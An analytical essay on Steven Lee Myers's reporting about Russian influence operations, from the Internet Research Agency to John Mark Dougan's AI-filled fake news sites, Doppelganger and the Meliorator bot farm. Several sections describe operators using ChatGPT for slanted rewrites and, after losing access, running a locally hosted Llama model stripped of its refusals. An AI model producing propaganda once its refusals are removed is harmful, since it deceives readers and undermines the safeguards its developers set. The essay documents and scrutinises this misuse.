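# Steven Lee Myers's reporting on Russian disinformation and generative AI

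## Myers and the Russian campaigns he covered before generative AI, 2022 to 2023

Steven Lee Myers reports on misinformation for The New York Times. Since 2022 he has followed Russia's efforts to sway politics in the United States and Europe, from anonymous accounts on small social networks to fake news sites full of articles written by generative AI. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, audio or video on request. His later reporting suggests that it lets one person do what once took a building full of staff. His first year on the subject shows the older way of working, which is needed to test that idea, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, three weeks after the US midterm elections he had been covering.

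Myers reported from Russia before he covered disinformation. He joined The Times in 1989 and, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Steven Lee Myers*, spent seven years in Russia while Vladimir Putin consolidated power, then two running the Baghdad bureau. His biography of Putin, *The New Tsar*, came out in 2015. He had just finished a posting as Beijing bureau chief when his editors moved him to misinformation in the spring of 2022, based in San Francisco. In the memo announcing the move, which Talking Biz News published, they wrote that he had not officially started but was "already off and running", having just written about the Kremlin's justifications for invading Ukraine. He still held the post after the 2024 election, when he gave an interview for PEN America's *How Did Disinformation Affect the Election*.

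### The troll factory as a baseline

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread on purpose, here by or for a state. *The Lies Putin Tells to Justify Russia's War on Ukraine* (Myers and Thompson, 2022) traces one example, the claim that the United States was making biological weapons in Ukraine. A Twitter account that also promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory made the claim go viral in English two days into the invasion. Russia's Defense Ministry then announced that it had found traces of such a programme, and Tucker Carlson aired the ministry's statement on Fox News. A Russian state news agency circulated Carlson's remarks in a Telegram post that drew more than a million views, so Russian readers could now hear the story from an American. This resembles narrative laundering, in which operators plant a false story in an obscure outlet and have others repeat it until its origin is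 hidden, although here the ministry spoke in its own name.

An influence operation is an organised effort, usually hidden, to shift opinion or politics in another country. The Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg "troll factory" that interfered in the 2016 US election, shows how much labour one could take. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a restaurateur with large government contracts, paid for it. *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the Justice Department's indictment of February 2018, described hundreds of employees, with separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. By July 2016 more than eighty of them worked on the unit aimed at Americans. They posted in day and night shifts to match US time zones, and the agency circulated lists of American holidays so that their invented personas would celebrate on the right days. Its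 monthly budget passed $1.25 million that September, though this also paid for work aimed at audiences in Russia and elsewhere.

Adrian Chen had already interviewed former staff for The New York Times Magazine in 2015, in a report that StopFake republished. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, worked 12-hour shifts, two days on and two days off. Over each two-day stretch, she had to write five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on other workers' posts. She was paid 41,000 rubles a month, about $777 at the time. The workers' writing was full of errors in grammar and logic, so management held grammar classes.

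Of the work described here, writing to a quota in a foreign language is about the easiest to hand to a text generator. Myers later made the comparison himself. The summary of one of his articles on WLRN's *Steven Lee Myers* page compares the "army of trolls" of 2016 with an American in Moscow who may be accomplishing much the same "all by himself". The comparison fits the writers better than the rest of the agency. Prosecutors also alleged that employees toured at least nine US states to gather intelligence, recruited and paid real Americans, and staged rallies, none of which a chatbot does. Distribution had already become easy before generative AI arrived. Elise Thomas, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told Myers and Thompson that reaching people in Idaho from Moscow used to take real work, but "now you can do it with the press of a button".

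Two more terms, attribution and level of confidence, matter for everything Myers has written since. Attribution is an evidence-backed finding that a particular person, company or state is behind an operation. Prosecutors had strong evidence against the agency because they could trace its funding. Prigozhin's companies paid it through about fourteen bank accounts and labelled the payments as software support. Outside researchers seldom see bank records, so they rely on how social media accounts behave and attach a level of confidence to their conclusions.

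Reach is how often content was seen, and effect is whether it changed what people believed or did. The Justice Department distinguished between them when it announced the charges in *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, noting that it did not allege that the scheme had altered the outcome of the 2016 election.

### Nora Berka and the Schmitz cartoons

Two days before the 2022 midterms, Myers reported that accounts linked to the agency were active again. The New York Times' *Russia Reactivates Its Trolls and Bots Ahead of Tuesday’s Midterms* (2022) opens with "Nora Berka", an account on Gab, a lightly moderated social network whose members are mostly American conservatives. After a year of silence, the account returned in August with abuse of President Biden and complaints about the cost of arming Ukraine. In September it posted a doctored photograph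 of Volodymyr Zelensky as a pole dancer showered with Biden's dollar bills. It had more than 8,000 followers, but most posts got little response. The busiest one Myers cited, about the FBI, drew 43 responses, 11 replies and 64 reposts.

Berka also kept linking to electiontruth.net, a new website that listed its address as a café in Cotter, Arkansas, a town of 900 people. The café had closed, and the owners of the produce shop and deli now at that address told The Times they knew nothing about the website.

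The Berka finding came from the cybersecurity company Recorded Future's *Malign Influence During the 2022 US Midterm Elections* (2022). The company's analysts tied the account to the Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens, a sham far-right news outlet from the 2020 campaign that Meta had traced to people associated with the Internet Research Agency. The outlet had reportedly paid $50 to $75 an article to American freelancers, who most likely didn't know whom they were working for.

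Myers took his other main example from Graphika, a firm that maps social networks. *Same Schmitz, Different Day* (Ronzaud, Stubbs and Williams, 2022) described political cartoons signed "Schmitz" that attacked Democrats in close races. One used racist motifs against Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Another falsely claimed that Tim Ryan, the Senate candidate in Ohio, would free all fentanyl dealers. Six new cartoons had appeared since 29 October, according to extracts in The Daily Cartoonist's *Russians Using Cartoons to Influence Midterms*. Graphika had earlier attributed the activity, with "medium confidence", to the people behind the sham newsroom.

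Within weeks, in December, Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Bad Reputation* (2022) covered 35 accounts and raised the attribution to high confidence. According to The Record's *Russian trolls found manipulating audiences on Trump’s Truth Social, new research finds*, one operator posted a screenshot of Twitter with the translation prompt in Russian, and others misused "a" and "the" in the way Russian speakers often do. A text generator would have corrected the articles. The accounts also promoted the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a self-described human rights group founded with Prigozhin's help. Clemson University researchers later connected Storm-1516, a Russian operation that stages false videos, to the same network through the foundation, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. On the eve of the midterms, Prigozhin had boasted, "We have interfered, are interfering and will continue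 to interfere," as quoted by Scripps News. Because he liked to look powerful, his admission supports the attribution better than it supports any claim that the interference succeeded.

Myers wrote that the campaigns showed "how vulnerable the American political system remains to foreign manipulation". Citing researchers, he said they were much smaller than those of 2016 but "no less pernicious" in reaching impressionable users.

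### Sullum's objections

Jacob Sullum sharply criticized the article in *U.S. Voters Are 'Vulnerable' to 'Foreign Manipulation,' No Matter How Inept*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He began with Myers's own figures, writing that if 64 reposts were the best available proof of Berka's influence, "it seems safe to say the republic will survive".

Sullum also objected to the word "reached" in Myers's statement that fake accounts "reached millions of voters" in 2016. He replied that millions of users might have seen such posts, but this did not establish whether they read them, or thought or voted differently afterwards. His example, a Facebook ad in which Satan arm-wrestled Jesus over Hillary Clinton's election, received 71 impressions and 14 clicks. According to Facebook's figures, which he also cited, about 3,000 ads cost $100,000 in total, compared with advertising revenue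 of $27 billion in 2016, and information operations made up less than a tenth of one per cent of the reach of civic content. Finally, he argued that Americans produce equally awful material themselves, and that conservatives who believe conspiracy theories do not need foreign help to do so.

Brian Liston, the Recorded Future analyst who identified Berka, told Myers that audiences on sites like Gab are "much, much smaller" but that operators can target them more precisely, since the users are mostly conservatives who may be more willing to accept conspiratorial claims. Edward Perez, a board member of an election security organisation and a former Twitter employee, argued that foreign states can ease off because they have already created enough division for Americans to spread disinformation on their behalf. Myers conceded that the exact impact on voters "may be hard to measure".

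Sullum is right about the midterm numbers, and Myers's own sources support him. Graphika reported "minimal traction" for the new cartoons, and Recorded Future thought the war had very likely weakened Russia's influence networks, which is hard to reconcile with the alarm in Myers's article. But those numbers cover only a few weeks. Recorded Future had logged thousands of engagements per post for cartoons from an earlier phase of the same campaign, and the December investigation found a few items that reached large audiences, including a fake Kid Rock post that Donald Trump Jr. shared on Instagram. Graphika's Tyler Williams told The Record that the operators "mostly scream into an echo chamber" but occasionally break out of it. That seems the fairest short description of the network, and it is closer to Sullum's view than to Myers's.

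The 2016 part of Sullum's case is weaker. One failed ad out of 3,000 proves little. Ads were also a small part of the agency's work, and its budget for one month was more than twelve times the ad spending Facebook counted over two years. The comparison with Facebook's revenue only shows how big Facebook is. Facebook's estimate of the agency's share of civic content is better evidence, though it too measures only reach.

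His central complaint holds, because Myers had no evidence that anyone changed their mind, and the US government was not collecting any. ODNI (2022), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, said in its report on the midterms that they do not analyse US opinion. Later studies tried to measure the effect directly, but in November 2022 "vulnerable" was a guess. Liston's point about targeting doesn't make it more than that. Precise targeting helps if the target might change their mind, but a Gab user who already loathes Biden can't be turned much further against him, though their views on Ukraine could perhaps shift somewhat more. Perez takes big campaigns as evidence of the danger and small ones as evidence that the big ones worked, so it is hard to say what would count against the argument.

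Sullum does not establish that the story was unimportant. Americans do write similar things unaided, as Perez all but said. But the 2018 charges rested on deception by foreigners who posed as Americans to get around election and disclosure laws, and prosecutors did not need to show that anyone was persuaded. Readers may reasonably want to know that someone posting as an enraged American patriot is an employee in St. Petersburg, whether or not the posts persuade anyone. Sullum also carelessly presented "no less pernicious" as Myers's own assurance, leaving out the words "researchers said".

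Myers had written that the accounts appeared intended to undermine American military aid to Ukraine. The declassified assessment of the midterms, which ODNI (2023) released in December 2023, supported his account of the motive. The intelligence agencies found that Russia had sought to denigrate the Democratic Party, "most likely to undermine US support for Ukraine", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Foreign Actors Targeted 2022 US Elections, Intelligence Community Reveals*. They also found that no foreign leader had ordered a campaign on the scale of 2016, according to CBS News.

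### The platforms step back

The trolls were on Gab partly because the larger networks kept removing them. Williams pointed out that Facebook and YouTube know how to catch fake personas working together, while the same people had "relatively free rein" on the fringe sites. Moderation had confined the Russians to small sites but had not stopped them.

On 14 February 2023, in *Combating Disinformation Wanes at Social Media Giants*, Myers and Grant (2023) wrote that YouTube had quietly cut its small team of misinformation policy experts the month before. The cuts were part of 12,000 layoffs at Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube. One of their three unnamed sources said that one person was left in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. Twitter had slashed its staff under Elon Musk, and Meta had moved attention and money to the metaverse, its virtual-worlds project. Angelo Carusone,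 who runs a liberal media watchdog, told them, "I wouldn’t say the war is over, but I think we’ve lost key battles" (quoted in Deccan Herald, *Combating disinformation wanes at social media giants*).

Staff numbers show what a company spends on a problem, but a smaller team with better software might remove as much as before. Anchor Change's *One Click Deeper*, a newsletter that went through the article the next day, called the question harder to answer than it looked but found "reason to worry". YouTube, at least, cut staff and later loosened its rules too. The New York Times reported in June 2025, in an article reprinted as The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), that the company had told moderators to leave up videos that served the public interest even if they might break its rules, and had not announced the change.

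## The fake local news sites and John Mark Dougan, from 2024

In 2022 Russian trolls had to look for an audience on other people's platforms, but by early 2024 Russian operators also had their own websites that looked like American local newspapers. Myers described them on 7 March 2024 in an article that also ran in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, as *Spate of mock news sites with Russian ties pop up in US*. He reported at least five, including D.C. Weekly, the New York News Daily, the Chicago Chronicle and the Miami Chronicle. The Chicago and New York sites both dated from 18 January. The Miami site appeared on 26 February, though its tagline claimed that it had delivered the news since 1937. The sites looked much alike because they all ran on WordPress, a common program for building websites.

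Alongside some true reports, the Miami Chronicle published a "leaked audio recording" of Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, apparently discussing a shift in American support for the Russian opposition after Alexei Navalny's death. Administration officials told Myers it was a crude fake. Sadeghi (2024), in *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*, describes running the clip through several AI detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The detectors rated it unlikely to be AI-generated, but a forensics specialist at the University of Michigan-Dearborn then concluded that someone had fabricated it and had probably processed it afterwards to defeat such tools.

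Myers called the sites "a technological leap" in Russia's efforts to dupe American readers. Patrick Warren of Clemson University, whose team had exposed D.C. Weekly the previous December, told him more modestly that AI had made this "even easier to do". Warren's wording fits the history better, because D.C. Weekly had existed in its current form since June 2021, and for its first two years its operators copied other sites' articles.

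On 29 May Myers identified John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Palm Beach County, Florida, as the man behind the network. Dougan had once emailed Florida voters while posing as a county commissioner. He fled to Moscow in 2016 after the FBI searched his home, and he faces 21 felony charges of extortion and wiretapping in Florida. According to the article, which West Hawaii Today republished, he had built more than 160 fake news sites and filled them with tens of thousands of articles, using commercial tools that included OpenAI's ChatGPT and its image generator DALL-E 3. Myers compared him with the troll factory and suggested that he might be doing its work "largely by himself".

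Sadeghi's count of 167 domains makes the network sound more impressive than it was. Of those, 132 had been registered between 6 and 12 May, less than three weeks before both articles came out, and at least 22 of the 167 still displayed only a web server's default page.

### How a site is filled

In *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), Recorded Future's analysts named the network CopyCop and worked out its routine largely from the operators' mistakes.

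The process starts with a real article from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, or Russian media. The analysts found some of the originals because uploaded pictures had kept Cyrillic filenames, which matched headlines on the Russian site Gazeta.ru. At D.C. Weekly, a language model also helped choose the articles by scoring candidates for importance. The score sometimes ended up in the published text, as Wack, Ehrett and colleagues noted in *Generative propaganda* (2025). For example, a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the IRS received a score of 75.

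A model then rewrites the story with a slant. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site still contained the operators' instruction to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Another leftover note listed who should be portrayed favorably (Republicans, Trump, Russia, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.) and unfavorably (Democrats, Biden, big corporations, the drug industry).

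Each site posted new articles every hour, evidently by machine, and by March 2024 the network had published over 19,000, not counting D.C. Weekly's. The operators also made up the reporters. D.C. Weekly's "Jessica Devlin" had the face of Judy Batalion, a Canadian writer who told NewsGuard she had never heard of the site.

All of this is cover. Sadeghi quotes a 2016 social media post in which Dougan explained the principle: "A fake-news site is nothing without real news."

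People make most of the fabrications. Typically, an unknown person in a YouTube video claims to be a whistleblower, one of the sites cites the video as evidence, and pro-Russian influencers, websites and officials pass the article on. This is narrative laundering, except that the operators now own the obscure outlet where the story starts. They also use generative AI, mainly to fake voices and faces. One video accused Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of helping a Russian steelmaker evade sanctions, and its presenter was probably a deepfake.

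Recorded Future found little or no sharing of the AI-rewritten articles on the new sites, except for those on one French site, while the human-made stories did significantly better (*Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*, June 2024). It also counted 1,041 invented journalists across 120 new sites, in most cases exactly ten per site.

### The sale of Highgrove

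On 31 March 2024 Dougan, who had been trading messages with Sadeghi for months, hinted to her that she would soon hear of the sale of "High Grove house" to Zelensky. Within three days the London Crier reported that the Ukrainian president had bought Highgrove, King Charles's country house, for £20 million. It said a former royal butler, Grant Harrold, had confirmed the sale. Dougan told Sadeghi the Crier was "a very well-read publication that has been around for a very long time", but its first domain was about a week old, according to Recorded Future's registration data.

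NewsGuard debunked the story within hours. Harrold said he had never made any such statement, and a Buckingham Palace source said the house still belonged to the Duchy of Cornwall estate. But Russian influencers posted the story on X, pro-Kremlin and state outlets picked it up, and the Russian Embassy in South Africa put it on its own X account. Accounts with ties to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that clones real news sites, reportedly shared it too. After six days NewsGuard had counted 7,300 articles and posts, with 1.3 million views in total. That averages fewer than 180 views each, but Recorded Future found one post that got more than 250,000 views in a day. So a few large accounts drew most of the views, and most of the copies must have reached very few people.

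An earlier D.C. Weekly story, which claimed that Zelensky had bought two luxury yachts with American aid, spread further. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, shared it in November 2023. In December J.D. Vance, then a senator, asked on Steve Bannon's podcast whether Americans should lose Social Security so that a Ukrainian minister "can buy a bigger yacht". Both already opposed aid to Ukraine, so the story probably did more to give them a talking point than to change their minds.

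### What NewsGuard counted

Myers wrote that other outlets and social media posts had cited Dougan's sites nearly 8,000 times between September 2023 and May 2024, and that more than 37 million people had seen them. Both numbers came from NewsGuard, but the second was a count of 37.7 million views, so someone who scrolled past the yacht story in five posts would be counted five times.

Sadeghi added up the views of articles and posts, in 16 languages, that repeated one of 19 false stories apparently originating in the network. There were 122,785 such items, so each had about 307 views on average. The total doesn't measure visits to the sites themselves. The operators tracked those with their own software and never published the results. The total also doesn't show how many viewers were American or how many believed what they saw.

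The count is a useful rough measure of how far 19 false stories travelled, but it doesn't measure their effect. By reporting views as people, Myers also made the reach sound bigger than NewsGuard had found.

### D.C. Weekly before and after AI

The best evidence of what generative AI did for the network comes from D.C. Weekly, because the site switched to it almost overnight. Wack and colleagues, including Warren and Darren Linvill, also of Clemson, downloaded the site's whole archive before they exposed it and studied the 22,889 articles it had posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, every story was copied word for word from a few sites, chiefly The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, sometimes with the source's name replaced. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published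 elsewhere the same day. One article from 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as the baseline.

To measure range, the researchers had software sort the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article's mix, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the mix becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 per cent, though the researchers call it almost double. Entropy is also an odd measure of breadth, because it captures how mixed the typical article was, not how many subjects the whole site covered. The change in sources, from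 a few hyperpartisan sites to mainstream American media and Russian-language state outlets, is more telling. A second method, which scored articles from 0 to 1 on particular topics, found that the score for guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases held up after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The score for American domestic news fell, which is strange for a site presented as a Washington newspaper.

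The researchers tested persuasion in a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and asked readers how much they agreed with an article's main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible whichever set the article came from.

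Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else about the operation had changed in September, and they had no information about its costs. The survey is also a limited guide to real readers because its panelists were asked to read the articles, while a visitor to the site may read only the headline. The articles were drawn at random from the site's war coverage, so most were probably cover material rather than the fabrications that spread. And with only twenty articles, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds are equally persuasive.

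A larger problem with using the study to support Myers's comparison with the troll factory is that D.C. Weekly never had a staff of writers for AI to replace. Before AI, its operators were copying and pasting, which is about the cheapest way to publish. The model let them use more sources, by translating Russian news and adding a slant to mainstream stories that lacked one, and it hid the plagiarism from a simple text search. Those advantages are useful to a propagandist, but much smaller than being able to do the work of the Internet Research Agency.

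### From Prigozhin's remnants to military intelligence

Myers's account of who was behind the sites changed within three months. In March he reported, citing experts and officials, that they appeared to involve remnants of the media empire of Prigozhin, who had financed the troll factory and had died the previous August. It was unclear who had taken over. Dougan published a rebuttal on D.C. Weekly two days later. According to Recorded Future, he said that he was an American citizen and owned the new domains, and denied that they were part of a Russian operation. The company's analysts also found little to link the sites to the troll factory, apart from the sites' promotion of Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice.

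The evidence against Dougan was mostly technical. Twelve sites sent their traffic data to a single server at falconeye.tech, a domain that researchers connected to his personal website, BadVolf.com. Recorded Future counted the sites by trying one site ID after another to see which the server accepted. Several sites shared the certificates that browsers use to set up secure connections, and at least one had an IP address belonging to Moscow's telephone network. Jose Lambiet, who had known Dougan for 20 years, told The Times that Dougan had admitted in January to creating the sites. Dougan told Myers that he did not operate them, which is hard to reconcile with his rebuttal in March or his advance knowledge of the Highgrove story.

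This was strong evidence that Dougan ran the sites, but only weak evidence of who backed him. Recorded Future saw only a "realistic possibility" of support or direction from the Russian government. Sadeghi looked for proof of state financing and found none, although she thought it defied logic that he could work as he did without the state's backing.

That October, Belton (2024) reported in the Washington Post article *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had been funding Dougan. Her article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, drew on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. The officer, Yury Khoroshenky, used the cover name Khoroshevsky and had paid money directly into Dougan's Moscow bank account since April 2022. Under the same cover name,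 he was deputy director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute that also subsidised and directed Dougan. He set tasks for Dougan and other foreign journalists, once demanding that they report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries, and promising bonuses. Dougan boasted to the institute's head, Valery Korovin, that D.C. Weekly was getting hundreds of thousands of views a month, though he had good reason to exaggerate because Korovin was helping to pay him.

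Dougan told The Post that he knew neither man and that the documents must be fabrications. His denial deserved some weight at the time, since a foreign intelligence service had supplied the documents and wanted them known, but it deserves much less now that hackers have published data from his devices, in November 2026. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reported that the files confirmed the institute's financing and included Dougan's communications with Khoroshevsky. Lyndell (2026) examined the hacked correspondence for the Russian investigative outlet The Insider and, in *Johnny on the spot*, describes Dougan as a go-between for the GRU and an informant for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

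The claim that Dougan worked "largely by himself" therefore looks doubtful. One man with a language model could fill the sites, but the people who paid him also gave him assignments, and other Russian networks spread the stories. The connection to Prigozhin's people has held up better than seemed likely in May 2024, because the Clemson researchers later found a link through his foundation.

### New sites and a home-run model

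The network continued after it was exposed. Within three days of Recorded Future's first report, the operators had registered 120 new domains. They moved the new sites to servers in the United States and stopped using the traffic tracker that had given them away, so they lost their own detailed statistics.

Access to Western AI systems was a bigger problem. In the spring of 2024 several of the sites began to have trouble using them, according to the documents in the Sun Journal article, and Dougan pressed Korovin for a powerful server that could run its own text generator. Some of the GRU officer's payments followed, and the new server was running by that summer. By October NewsGuard's cumulative count of views had grown from 37.7 million to 64 million, an increase of about 26 million in under five months.

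Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies the likely replacement as a version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, modified so that it no longer refused requests. With eight billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a good home computer. The exact version is an educated guess, based partly on a note left in one article that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, and models are often wrong about their own cutoff dates. There is stronger evidence that Dougan was running a model himself. During an interview with French television, his screen showed a script for Ollama, a program that runs language models locally. He had also talked about an uncensored Llama model at a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, where he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news".

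Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and it probably did here. The network published some pages with the chatbot's request for clarification instead of news. Losing access therefore lowered the quality of the network's text but didn't stop the network, and the lower quality matters little because the text is only cover and hardly anyone shares it.

The analysts found at least 200 new sites in 2025, in addition to 94 aimed at the German election that February. Of these, 141 posed as French news outlets, and others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. As in 2024, the total overstates the operation's success. Only six of 35 new American-themed sites had carried an original fabrication or come up on social media by September. Recorded Future considered the improvements in method marginal, but still rated the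 network's impact as significant compared with that of other Russian operations, because its fabrications regularly drew genuine engagement.

By then the company was using CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for the same network. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the network was still spreading false claims, about three Democrats, before the US midterms of November 2026. Dougan may have mattered less to it by then. Lyndell writes of his "rise and fall" as a Russian asset, and the fabrications continued despite his fall.

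## Doppelganger, the AI bot farm and the official response, 2022 to early 2025

Doppelganger copies real news outlets, whereas Dougan's sites posed as newspapers that had never existed. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels nonprofit, identified the operation in 2022. Its operators have impersonated The Washington Post, Fox News, NATO, the German police and the French Foreign Ministry, according to OPB's *U.S. accuses Russia of sophisticated influence campaigns against U.S. voters* (2024).

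The operators usually give a cloned site the outlet's own web address with a different ending, so that it looks right at a glance. Their copy of the French magazine Le Point, for example, is at lepoint.fyi instead of lepoint.fr. Hardly anyone would type that in, so they bring readers there with Facebook ads and posts from fake accounts. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the security company Alethea, describes four stages that a link passes through: a throwaway domain, a page that hides the destination, a redirect server and finally the fake article. In 2024 many of the articles opened only for visitors whose internet address was in the target country, which would also have kept out a moderator in California. The operators sometimes got this wrong, and some German and Polish articles could be read only from France.

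The ads were quick and cheap to make. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) describes a cartoon of German taxpayers throwing money into the Ukrainian army's grave. An artist finished it on 14 November 2023. Three days later it was running on Facebook under the page name "Clever Finance Kingdom", where it reached more than 4,130 users in a day for less than $100. Facebook approved 34 more copies over the weekend.

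The artist worked for the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company founded by Ilya Gambashidze. In December 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook, had named the agency and a partner company, Structura, as participants in the campaign. The attribution became much stronger in 2024, when the Estonian outlet Delfi and the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung obtained thousands of the agency's internal files. Bouchaud and colleagues matched 76 cartoons from the leak to 360 Facebook ads, using software that recognises an image even after someone has added a border. At least three of the cartoons appeared in ads on the day they were drawn, before anyone outside the agency could have copied them from older ads.

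Newer leaks connect the agency to the Kremlin's daily business. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, quote a July 2024 chat in which a Kremlin official wrote that they were "still waiting for the go-ahead from SVK". SVK is probably Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in Russia's Presidential Administration.

### What Doppelganger used AI for

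The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024), which describes four groups of accounts the company banned. One group generated short comments in five languages for X and 9GAG, a meme site. Another translated articles from Russian into English and French. A third wrote and corrected French articles, and the last turned material from a German-language Doppelganger site into Facebook posts.

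People still did much of the work. The Russian articles appear to have been original compositions. The memes and videos posted with the comments did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, and some of the memes were years old. At a meeting in June 2023, agency staff discussed using ChatGPT for cartoons in the style of Monet and Kandinsky, but OpenAI's models refused when Doppelganger's operators asked them to draw European politicians. The leak contained 452 cartoons by the agency's own artists.

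OpenAI could see only how people used its own models, so this is a minimum. US prosecutors later alleged that the operation had also used generative AI to fill websites posing as American news outlets, according to DFRLab's *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election* (2024). Even so, the models mostly took over translation and comment writing, jobs the Internet Research Agency had given to shift workers with quotas.

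The comments did badly on 9GAG, where a typical post got five to ten upvotes, mostly from the operation's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. Other users often called the accounts bots. On X, a typical post had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggests that other bots shared it. OpenAI put the activity in the second-lowest of six categories of impact. The company had an interest in playing down the harm done with its product, but the public votes strongly support its assessment.

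### The Meliorator bot farm

On 9 July 2024 The New York Times reported that the Justice Department had disrupted a different Russian network of fake accounts on X. West Hawaii Today ran the article without a byline as *US and allies target Russian bots working to spread propaganda*. The Times compared the operation with Russia's efforts in 2016, as Myers had done with Dougan's work six weeks earlier, and wrote that AI could now produce in minutes what had once "required an army of office workers".

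The software was called Meliorator. Its operators obtained two internet domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com, from an American provider, ran email servers on them and used the resulting addresses to register accounts on X. The software invented personas for the accounts, and could then write their posts and have them like, repost and comment on one another's posts. Operators managed the personas from a control panel called "Brigadir" and spread material through a tool called "Taras", according to a summary from an advisory by American, Canadian and Dutch agencies, quoted in *Global security alliance warns of Russian disinformation campaign using Meliorator*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Media Uses AI-Powered Software to Spread Disinformation* explains that Meliorator could also adjust the topic and framing of a message to the type of person a bot was supposed to be.

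One bot, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video of Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Soviet Union. Another, "Sue Williamson", claimed to live in Gresham and had the line "Think for yourself" in her profile.

The Justice Department traced the project to RT, whose press office replied to The Times, "Farming is a beloved pastime for millions of Russians." The department's affidavits say that an unnamed "Individual A", a deputy editor-in-chief at RT in early 2022, led development of the software because the network's managers wanted ways to distribute material beyond television. The developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022. In early 2023 an FSB officer set up what prosecutors call a private intelligence organisation, with the Kremlin's approval and money. Individual A and other RT employees joined it, and its members had access to the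 bots.

This account is detailed, but prosecutors announced no charges, so no trial was expected to test it. The Times also went further than the department on two points. It named the person then listed on RT's website as deputy editor-in-chief, although prosecutors had only said that Individual A held the post in early 2022. It also wrote that the department "took down" 968 accounts, but the FBI had obtained a warrant to search them. X suspended a significant number before the government acted and voluntarily suspended the rest for breaking its terms of service.

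The Times took this as a sign that X would work with the authorities despite Elon Musk's promises to keep them out. That is fair, but removing bots that broke X's own rules was a small concession. The company declined to discuss its role.

The comparison with an army of office workers is weaker for Meliorator than it was for Dougan. Work on the software began more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and it took a team of developers, an intelligence officer and Kremlin funding. The posts that prosecutors chose as examples mostly shared videos of Putin, and writing those did not require AI. The software probably saved the most work by creating and running the fake personas that posted them. Neither the department's announcement nor The Times reported how many real users saw the posts.

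Prosecutors justified the seizures by arguing that the FSB's use of American domains violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions, and that paying for the domains violated money-laundering laws. Neither argument depends on whether the posts were true, which avoids a dispute over free speech. But this approach only reaches infrastructure in the United States, and a new domain costs a few dollars.

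Bret Schafer of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, made a similar point to The Times. He welcomed the action but compared it to drug seizures at the US border, because for every campaign the authorities catch there are "likely many, many more that have evaded detection". This was a guess, since undetected campaigns can't be counted, but he had some reason for it. In May his organisation had reported that fake websites, including one called Man Stuff News, had spread thousands of RT's articles under other names.

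### The September seizures

The Justice Department (2024) announced the seizure of 32 Doppelganger domains on 4 September. In an affidavit, investigators alleged that the Social Design Agency, Structura and a third Russian organisation, ANO Dialog, had used the domains under the direction of the Presidential Administration, and of Kiriyenko in particular. Prosecutors again relied on money-laundering law, and this time also on criminal trademark law. Trademark law suits cloned sites because a counterfeit Washington Post infringes the newspaper's trademark whatever its articles claim.

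The department also published translations of the companies' planning documents. Attorney General Merrick Garland said one of them listed as a goal securing Russia's preferred outcome in the presidential election, according to JURIST's *US Justice Department announces measures targeting Russian disinformation* (2024). That is good evidence of intent, though agencies tend to promise a lot in plans for their clients.

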